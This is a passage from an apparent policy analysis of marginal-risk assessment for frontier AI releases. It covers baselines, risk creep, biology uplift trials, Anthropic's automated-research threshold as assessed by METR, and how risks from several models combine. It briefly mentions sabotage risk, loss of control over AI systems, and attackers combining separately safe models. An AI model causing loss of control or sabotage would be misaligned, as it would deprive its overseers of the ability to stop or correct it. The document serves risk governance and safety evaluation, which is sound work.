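The main objection to this approach is that a general-purpose model has no single operating environment. The same model might help a student with homework, write software for a bank and summarise a patient's records. Buhl and colleagues think such open-ended use makes it particularly difficult to predict how frontier AI will cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety cases are the right approach for such a fast-changing technology.

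Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf lists 17 sample fields for AI use, from law to conservation, and asks assessors to consider how the users, data and other parts of the system interact in each. This approach works well for a company that builds a product for one purpose, but attackers do not restrict themselves to a developer's intended uses.

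When assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse, a developer may not need to describe every use of a model. A student's use and a bank's use can share a deployment world if the same attackers, rival models and outside defences determine the risk in both. Grouping uses this way is less helpful for everyday harms. Bad homework advice and a bad summary of a patient's records have different consequences, so each needs its own assessment.

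A conditional permission loses most of its value for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after release. The argument for release then has to hold in every world that might plausibly arise while people still have copies, so this standard is close to the worst-case rule.

Some conditions are more permanent than others, however. If an equally capable open-weight model is already public, nobody can take it back, so a developer who has correctly identified World B doesn't need to worry about a return to World A. A release that relies on strong outside defences is riskier, because governments can cut funding for them and companies can stop screening orders.

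The method best suits deployments where one organisation controls access and can see how people use the model. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters can specify which staff may use it, which records it can read and who must check each letter. A developer can do the same for a model it uses only internally, as DeepMind's reviewers wanted.

It is less certain that this approach suits an online service open to the public, whose developer controls access but knows little about customers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting a model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. The company can then ban the account or restrict the service, although it still needs outside information about rival models and defences.

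Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. If a hospital relies on one to flag dangerous drug combinations, switching it off without warning could endanger patients. A conditional case for such a service should therefore include a fallback, such as an older model, or a way to disable help with hacking while keeping the medical functions running.

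## Which baseline a model should be compared with

Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a deployment world and still report different marginal risks because they use different baselines. In World B, where attackers can already download an equally capable model, the new model adds 0.1 percentage points to total risk. A reviewer who compares it with the AI of 2023 is in effect assessing it in World A, where nothing comparable exists and it adds 0.8 points. Under a limit of 0.2 points, the model passes only if it is compared with today's models.

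### Five possible baselines

Some companies compare a new model with the tools available at a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as dangerous if it helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons meaningfully more than unlimited access to 2021 tools would. Other companies compare a new model with whatever people can use now. The table lists the main choices.

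| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People working without AI | Whether the model can replace scarce skills | The apprentice standard in the 2024 cyber template |
| The world before modern AI | How far AI has changed the danger since a fixed date | OpenAI, tools of 2021 |
| The developer's previous model | Whether an upgrade changed the danger | AISI's 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
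| The best model now available | Whether attackers gain anything over what they have | Microsoft, current open-weight models |
| The likely world without the release | What the decision itself changes | Anthropic's 2025 clause on rivals about to pass a threshold |

Comparing a model with people is easy to understand but is a poor guide to the risk the model adds. For example, a model that matches an ordinary programmer adds little risk in a world with millions of programmers.

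Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy, because the developer has both and can run the same tests on each. The comparison is most useful for deciding when a new assessment is needed. In its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) describes a promise to report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because Opus 4.5 stays the reference point, a series of small upgrades will eventually trigger a report even if no single upgrade would.

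*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, with the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. It finds that most evaluations still do not make such comparisons systematically. Comparing test scores alone can mislead, because a closed model may refuse a dangerous question that an equally capable downloadable model would answer, which makes the downloadable model more useful to an attacker.

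A model should be compared with the world that would likely exist without its release, because only that baseline isolates the effect of releasing it. Suppose total annual risk is 0.5% before a release and 0.7% six months later. If cuts to hospital security budgets would have raised it to 0.65% anyway, the release added 0.05 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the full increase of 0.2 points to the release.

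The baseline also depends on what rivals plan to release. If a rival will publish an equally capable open-weight model in three months, a release in World A mostly brings the danger forward. It adds about 0.2 points in the first year instead of 0.8, provided that having both models is no worse than having one. But the lower figure depends on a forecast that the developer has an interest in making. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

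### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), a workshop paper, sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which type they used. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

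Baselines can also be inconsistent within a single document. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons and a 2024 baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. For cyberattacks, it asks whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations, but gives no date. If a rival's model had already removed those bottlenecks, a literal reader could conclude that no later model would meet this threshold.

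Some of these differences make sense. OpenAI wants to know whether AI is speeding up its own researchers, so their recent productivity is a reasonable baseline. But because the cyber threshold is undated, readers can't tell whether a model that OpenAI would class as dangerous in one year would also be classed as dangerous in another.

Anthropic's policy has a similar mixture. In version 3.4, from July 2026, a model crosses the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known types of weapons covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, but the policy does not state what those people would have without the model.

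"Pre-AI" is a loose label for a world with the best models of 2023, since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. A model might be a large improvement on the tools of 2021 but a noticeably smaller one on the chatbots of 2023. Developers who use a fixed date as the baseline therefore need to agree on the date for their results to be comparable.

### How small increases accumulate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares fixed historical standards with marginal assessments, which change with the market. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The report warns that marginal assessments may allow "risk creep", in which small steps like those in Krueger's argument add up across many models.

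Suppose total risk starts at 0.1% a year. A reviewer allows a release if it raises total risk by no more than 10% over the level with the best model then available. Each new model raises total risk by the full 10% and becomes the baseline for the next.

| Releases so far | Total risk a year | Latest increase | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.110% | 10% | 10% |
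| 2 | 0.121% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.161% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.259% | 10% | 159% |

All ten releases pass, yet total risk ends at 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, times its starting level. The second release would have failed against the original baseline. If six developers each released four such models in a year, total risk would rise almost tenfold.

Each release also adds more risk than the last, with the first adding 0.010 percentage points and the tenth 0.024, although both are 10% increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating the size of an increase instead of its percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of 0.010 percentage points per release would help, but ten releases at that limit would still double the risk to 0.20%.

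The calculation leaves out improvements in defence. If defenders cut total risk by 5% after each release, it would end at 1.55 times its starting level. If they cut it by 10% each time, it would end about 10% below where it began. Total risk can therefore fall under a moving baseline, but a reviewer who looks only at the latest step could not tell whether it was falling or had more than doubled.

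Small changes are also hard to measure. Nobody can detect a 10% change in the probability of an event expected once in a thousand years, so testers measure models' abilities instead. Even then, a small improvement from one model to the next can be hidden by the ordinary variation between test runs. Testers are more likely to notice the gap between the newest model and a fixed reference, because that gap keeps growing.

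*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that when developers' frameworks compare new models with earlier AI instead of with people or older tools, the developers risk treating a growing ability to do harm as acceptable progress. Such comparisons make sense only if the earlier level of risk was acceptable.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a method for assessing AI systems when nobody knows the right answers, makes that assumption openly. In its example, two people score each application an organisation receives, and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two with a language model. *MARIA* accepts the existing human process as tolerable and assesses whether the new arrangement is riskier. Accepting the baseline is reasonable when an organisation has used the process for years and can survive its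 failures, but much less so when the baseline is the best frontier model, which may have been available for only a few weeks and whose worst effects may not have happened yet.

### What a fixed baseline leaves out

A reviewer who always compares models with the AI of 2023 will notice accumulated change, but will learn less each year about whether to allow a particular release. Suppose two developers want to release models in World B. One model adds nothing to what attackers can already download, and the other adds 0.3 points. Compared with the AI of 2023, both look very dangerous and exceed a limit of 0.2 points, so the reviewer can't tell that only the second release would make things worse.

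The result also differs from attributed risk. In World B, attackers using the new model account for only 0.6 points of risk because some attackers use other models instead. A 2023 baseline excludes those other models and gives 0.8 points, so it overstates both the harm attackers would do with this model in the real world and the harm that blocking it would prevent.

One of the Frontier Model Forum's two further objections to fixed standards is the collective action problem that Anthropic also raised, in which a careful developer falls behind while others continue with weaker safeguards. The forum's members would bear much of that disadvantage, so they have a stake in this argument.

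The forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a cheap laboratory kit went on sale in 2024 and made a dangerous experiment much easier. If assessors compare people using a new model and the kit with people limited to the tools of 2021, they will attribute some of the kit's effect to the model. They can avoid this by holding only the AI constant and updating everything else, including the kit, other equipment and outside defences. Anthropic's example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023 fits this approach better than OpenAI's reference to the tools of 2021.

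Even then, the comparison becomes more hypothetical over time. People learn skills from AI, publish AI-written guides and build new software with it. An assessor who excludes every AI model released after 2023 from the baseline has to decide whether to exclude those skills, guides and software too. It will also get harder to find people for a control group who still work as they did in 2023.

### A developer's own earlier releases

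A moving baseline may include dangers the developer itself created. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a baseline should include a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. The company clauses that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025 differ on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic referred to "another" developer, which excludes their own models. Microsoft referred to "currently available open-weights models" and Google DeepMind to "other publicly available models". Read literally, both phrases could include models the company itself had released.

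Whether a new model can legitimately be compared with an earlier one depends partly on whether the developer can still withdraw the earlier model. Suppose a company runs an online model that adds 0.40 points to total risk, and wants to replace it with one that adds 0.45. The upgrade adds only 0.05 points compared with keeping the old model, but 0.45 compared with offering neither, which is over the limit of 0.2. Since the company could do either, the 0.05-point difference justifies choosing the new model over the old one only if the company would otherwise keep the old one running, and it does not justify running either model.

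A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake. If better filters meant that the replacement would add only 0.30 points, it would still exceed the limit, and the reviewer might block it. Unless the reviewer also ordered the company to withdraw the old model, blocking the upgrade would leave 0.10 points of avoidable risk in place. A reviewer of a hosted model therefore needs to compare the upgrade both with the old service and with no service.

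Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" gives a useful test for which risks belong in the baseline. A developer can avoid the risk from a model it hosts by switching the model off, so it should not include that risk.

Choosing a baseline is harder for an open-weight model because the developer cannot recall it. To estimate correctly what the next release would change, a reviewer has to include the earlier model in the baseline. But if each release becomes background for the next, a developer could make the world steadily more dangerous while being responsible only for the latest step. The reviewer could address this by also keeping a running total of the risk each developer has added, measured from the world before its first dangerous release. This total would not change the effect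 of the next decision, but the reviewer could use it to set how much the developer has to spend on outside defences, or to limit how much more risk it may add.

### Reporting against two baselines

Chen, Ma and colleagues recommend that assessors report the difference against each declared baseline, such as people alone, an earlier system and no system. A frontier developer could report how much risk its model adds compared with the AI of 2023 and with the best model now available. This would follow Alaga and Chen's advice to make the baseline clear, and readers could see when a small marginal risk was added to a large existing one.

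A regulator can decide from the two figures only when both lead to the same verdict. A weak model would pass against both baselines, and a model far ahead of every rival would probably fail against both. The disputed cases are capable models that resemble something already available, like the one in World B, whose figures are 0.8 points against the 2023 baseline and 0.1 against current models. When two systems have conflicting results, *MARIA* counts one as better only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the assessor calls them incomparable, which is honest, but a regulator still has to allow or block the release. As AI improves, more releases will probably be disputed, because almost any useful frontier model will look dangerous compared with the AI of 2023 but add little risk compared with its nearest rival.

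A regulator could instead use both baselines, the fixed one to decide which models need strong safeguards and full disclosure, and the moving one to estimate what blocking a particular release would achieve. OpenAI's framework already works roughly this way for biological weapons. OpenAI classifies models against a 2021 baseline and considers rivals only when adjusting safeguards.

That division would not prevent risk from accumulating unless somebody also limited the total. Suppose a regulator kept the 10% allowance for each release but capped the total increase at 50% over the starting level. Four releases would bring total risk to 1.46 times the starting level, and the regulator would reject a fifth because it would raise the total to 1.61 times. The fifth developer would reasonably complain that its model raised risk by the same percentage as the four the regulator had approved. The regulator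 could reserve part of the 50% for later developers, or require the earlier ones to strengthen their safeguards until there was room for another release.

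## What uplift and acceleration studies compare against

Developers often measure a model's danger with an uplift trial, which tests how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The researchers set the baseline by deciding what the people without the model may use instead. A reviewer who puts the result into a safety case adopts that baseline, even if nobody has pointed it out.

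### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit similar people, split them at random into two groups and give both groups the same task. One group uses the model, while the control group has only resources such as websites and textbooks. Because the split is random, a large enough gap between the groups' results is probably due to the model and not to differences in skill.

Suppose 60% of people succeed at a task with a new model. The model's uplift depends on which of three control groups the researchers chose.

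| What the control group may use | Success in the control group | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | 20% | 40 | 3.0 |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 30% | 30 | 2.0 |
| The best model anyone can download today | 50% | 10 | 1.2 |

The new model is equally capable in every row. Only the last row estimates what an attacker would gain from its release in World B, where an equally or nearly as capable model is already public.

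Most large developers have built such a comparison into their limits for biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the forum's members mostly ask whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to make biological weapons, "compared to other available resources". They have not agreed on how much help is significant. The forum also warns that information may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory or materials, so a 40-point uplift in the quality of written plans can't be read as an equal rise in the chance of an attack.

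### Biology trials from 2024 to 2026

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. In the same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). They had teams of three spend up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical attack, some with only the internet and others also with a language model. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are far weaker than current ones.

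To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had the model with its safeguards removed.

Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices on a larger scale. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience did laboratory work for eight weeks, about half of them with AI models and the rest with only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on problems at a computer for up to 13 hours, also with either AI models or only the internet.

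| Trial | Result with AI, compared with internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Accuracy 0.88 points higher out of 10 for biologists, 0.25 for students | Not statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | No clear difference in how workable the plans were | Only about a dozen main teams |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Average score of 63% instead of 25% | 13 points either way on each score |
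| Laboratory trial, 2026 | 4 of 77 people finished the core tasks, instead of 5 of 76 | Success on a typical task 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely, best estimate 1.4 |
| Computer trial, 2026 | Answers 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 times |

Anthropic's scores amount to an uplift of about 2.5 times. If both scores were off by 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. If the control group scores 25%, even a perfect plan would show only a fourfold uplift, and the maximum would be much higher with a weaker control group.

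The two trials from 2026 measured different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Someone who gets a correct answer from a model still has to handle small volumes of liquid, keep samples clean and notice when something has gone wrong. The laboratory trial suggests that tests of knowledge may overstate how much models help with such work, although AI did save its users time and attempts on one task.

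The laboratory trial could also easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished in either group. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and the trial had fewer than 80 in each.

Novices may also get less help from a model than it could give. In the computer trial, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that novices cannot always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, and recommends giving them more training in future trials. An attacker with months to practise might resemble trained participants more than someone who first used the model in an experiment. A negative result for novices is also weak evidence about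 trained scientists, who can judge what the model tells them.

### Control groups when web search includes AI

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries above ordinary search results in the United States, so a control group told to use "only the internet" may now be using AI without trying to. Control participants can also open a chatbot on their phones, and if some do, the trial understates the uplift over having no AI.

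Researchers can block the control group's access to AI tools and summaries, or they can allow ordinary search, including any AI summaries it shows. Suppose 20% of the control group succeed with AI blocked and 35% succeed with ordinary search, while 50% of people given the new model succeed. The uplift is 30 points in the first trial and 15 in the second. The first trial estimates how much AI has changed the danger. The second better estimates what the new release adds, although a determined attacker would use the best model already available, not just search summaries.

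A trial with three groups could compare the new model with both no AI and the best existing model. It would cost more than a trial with two groups, especially because the difference between the two groups using AI is likely to be small. Halving the difference that researchers want to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants they need.

It is also getting harder to find people who will work without AI. In early 2025, the independent evaluator METR had experienced programmers complete tasks from their own software projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a follow-up described in a February update (METR, 2026), some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered.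 It could not reliably measure how long a task took when a programmer had several AI agents working at once.

METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers the follow-up only very weak evidence of how much. If the programmers who benefit most from AI drop out of the trial because they refuse to work without it, the measured average speed-up will be too low. Biology novices are unlikely to drop out for this reason yet, but researchers could face the same problem in any field as people come to rely on AI for ordinary study.

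### Two comparisons for gpt-oss

A developer can compare a new model's test scores with those of other models instead of recruiting a control group. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might after downloading it. They then compared the trained model with closed models and existing open-weight ones.

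The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous abilities in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it was not substantially more capable than the best models available. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 helped to show that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's danger threshold, but not what the release would add for attackers. They could not download o3, retrain it or remove its safeguards, so a weaker model that let them do so could still give them more practical help. The comparison with open-weight models addressed this directly, since attackers could already download and modify those models. But on its own, it could have justified releasing a very dangerous model as long as an equally dangerous one was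 already public. Together, the two results made a stronger case for release than either did alone.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A developer cannot run a controlled trial of how much AI speeds up its research as a whole, because there is no second copy of the company working without AI. It has to compare its current progress with its past progress or with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anthropic uses both comparisons in its policy.

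Either of two developments would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly due in large part to automated research. The new pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

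A doubled pace means two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, a combined ninefold gain. A company moving at double that pace would see an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

The two comparisons can disagree, which prompted the July 2026 revision. In the invented cases below, the fastest past pace without AI was 10 points a year on a capability index.

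| What happens | Pace now | Pace expected without AI | Compared with the past | Compared with no AI | Pace requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | Not met |
| Extra computing power does most of the work | 20 | 16 | 2.0 times | 1.25 times | Not met |
| AI causes the whole increase | 20 | 10 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | Met |

In July, Anthropic ruled out the case in the first row when it decided that being faster than a world without AI was not enough to cross the threshold. A company that compared itself only with that world would have declared the threshold crossed. In the second row, a company that compared itself only with its own past would have declared the same, even though AI had contributed little.

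Reporters have not always distinguished between the two comparisons. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as setting the threshold at a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which is a comparison with the past. A story carried by Webull instead asked whether research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A reader of the Webull story would expect the threshold to be crossed in the first row of the table.

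### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own progress between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline. The assessment followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the main finding as a roughly doubled pace of improvement on well-defined tasks.

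The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. Outsiders who track only released models would therefore have seen less acceleration.

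When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the wider comparison would understate its progress.

The measured speedup also depends on which past period is used for comparison. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that frontier progress had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, around the time developers began training models to reason through problems at length. A company improving by 16 points a year would have doubled the earlier pace but barely exceeded the later one.

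Anthropic's rule uses the fastest extended pace the company has seen, so that the baseline isn't too slow. But that period must also predate significant contributions from AI, and by 2025 Anthropic's researchers were using AI to write code. If that help was significant, METR's baseline was too fast for the rule, and a pace just short of double that baseline could still cross the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought its models had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast.

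METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Even if the pace of progress has doubled, that share would not put Anthropic over its threshold under a strict reading of its rule, which requires the current pace to be double both the past pace and the pace without AI. If the past pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and the current pace is only 1.67 times that.

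If the pace exactly doubles, the company passes the no-AI comparison only when AI caused the entire increase or when progress would have slowed without AI. Such a slowdown is realistic, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic may also not intend such a strict reading, because its rule requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation. METR's 80% is too uncertain to settle whether the company passes, but the calculation shows that AI can cause most of a doubling without itself doubling the pace.

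### Faster researchers and faster progress

Companies also ask staff how much AI speeds up their work. The baseline here is the employee's own estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. A May survey by METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because people often use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If a researcher uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand, that is 30 times as fast, but the company gains very little if the chart was barely worth making. Measuring only speed can also miss the benefit when AI makes a more valuable project possible.

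METR found little useful evidence about risk in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Even an accurate survey would not measure the pace of progress. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader gives the example of researchers who spend half their time on code. If the rest of their work stays as slow and as necessary as before, instant coding could at most double their output.

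Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a doubled pace of progress to the speed-up that researchers would need. Anthropic's example of a ninefold gain in a year, threefold from computing power and threefold from algorithms, illustrates the calculation. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, so researchers have to fit three years of improvements into one.

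Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output without more computing power for experiments would then take nine times as much effective labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, but both figures are unreliable. Cotra's depends heavily on how much computing power is assumed to matter, and staff reports have the weaknesses that METR found in surveys. Under Cotra's assumptions, staff who were twice as productive would fall far short of doubling the pace of AI progress.

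### A threshold crossed by expectation

In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less definite in the private version it shared with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup factor of just under two. Anthropic called a factor above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

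METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private evidence, concluded from METR's report on progress up to October that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

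On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this, because the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner defends using forecasts on the grounds that by the time a new model's benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind that model is already finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

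Forecasts add another baseline problem because Anthropic has to predict both how fast it will improve with AI and how fast it would have improved without it. A doubling looks closer if the company is optimistic about future models or pessimistic about progress without AI. In the filing, Anthropic gave neither figure and did not name the models it had in mind. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers move faster, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

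The day before the filing, Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend across several. However, Anthropic's requirement for outside review depends on whether a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold, while a doubled pace is measured across a series of models. The company has not specified which model would trigger the review if its overall pace crosses the threshold.

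## Whether risks from several models overlap, add up or compound

A developer can argue that its model adds little risk only if other models would cause most of the same harm anyway. This is often the case when attackers can swap one model for another. Accidents are different, because a second unsafe model can fail whether or not the first one does, and interacting models may fail in ways that neither would alone. In the table, each model alone has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year.

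| How the risks combine | Total risk with n models | One model | Two models | Five models | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: attackers can use any of the models | p | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Add up: accidents are independent | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 1% | 1.99% | 4.90% | 0.96 points |
| Compound: each pair can also fail together | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − q)ᵐ | 1% | 2.48% | 9.55% | 2.76 points |

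Here p is the 1% risk from each model, m is the number of pairs, and q is the chance that a pair causes a catastrophe together (0.5%, an invented figure). Five models form ten pairs, which account for about half the total risk. The developer of the fifth model could honestly report zero marginal risk from misuse, but the model might still add a lot of risk through accidents or interactions.

### Attackers who can choose between models

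If every attacker uses the model with the weakest safeguards, total misuse risk depends on that model alone:

Total risk = the largest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ

Each r is the misuse risk if that model were the only one available. Suppose three equally capable models have misuse risks of 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.0%. Total risk is 1.0%. The developer of the safest model could strengthen its safeguards, or weaken them until its own risk reached 1.0%, without changing total risk. But if the least careful developer cut its model's risk to 0.1%, total risk would fall to 0.3%, and the safeguards on the 0.3% model would start to affect total risk.

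Real attackers do not always find and use the weakest model. Williams and colleagues identified three conditions that would have to hold for a developer to lower its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival without raising misuse risk, and they doubt all three.

| Condition | Their judgement | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness: attackers know about the rival's model | Questionable | Its dangerous abilities may not be public, and attackers may choose a better-known model |
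| Low switching costs: attackers can easily move to it | Questionable | Switching is probably easy in most cases, but an open-weight model can be hard to run |
| No complementarities: using both models gives no extra help | Unlikely | The models may have different strengths |

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that models judged safe separately can enable harm when used together.

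Small failures of these conditions can change a verdict. Let s be the share of the harm done through a new model that attackers would have managed anyway by other means. Then:

Marginal risk = attributed risk × (1 − s)

In World B, where attackers can already download an equally capable model, attributed risk is 0.6 points and s is five-sixths, so marginal risk is 0.1 points. Marginal risk stays within the limit of 0.2 points only if s is at least two-thirds. Suppose a fifth of the attackers have never heard of the downloadable model, and a sixth of the others cannot run it. Then s falls to two-thirds, and marginal risk is exactly at the limit. If a tenth of those who can run it also need the new model's help, s falls to three-fifths, marginal risk rises to 0.24 points, and the reviewer has to reject the release.

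A developer that announces it is lowering its safeguards because a rival's model is dangerous could also make attackers aware of that model.

### Accidents and harms that grow with use

A rival's recklessness gives a developer almost no excuse for accidents, as with Krueger's two careless virus laboratories. Williams and colleagues make the same point about loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Two models that each have a 1% chance of causing loss of control could make it roughly twice as likely as one model would.

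Independent risks can each seem negligible and still add up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines engineers who ignore any chance of catastrophe of one in a million or less. If there are many nuclear reactors, each with many parts that have a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any day, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. Similarly, a thousand AI deployments that each have a yearly risk of 0.001% would have a combined yearly risk of about 1%.

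AI accidents are unlikely to be fully independent. In a footnote to the forum post *Marginal risk is BS*, Krueger points out that developers all use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe, the others may be unsafe for the same reason. Suppose five models share a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing accidents this year. The chance of at least one accident is 1%, the same as for a single model, so the other four seem to add no risk.

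But a shared flaw would make all five models fail at once. Suppose each accident would kill 300 people, and a reviewer counts only events with at least 1,000 deaths in a year. Four models would have to fail in the same year to reach that number. Five independent models would do so about once in 20 million years, and five models with the shared flaw about once in 100 years. With the shared flaw, the first three releases add no risk, the fourth adds one percentage point, and the fifth adds nothing, so a reviewer who looked only at the fifth release would miss the danger.

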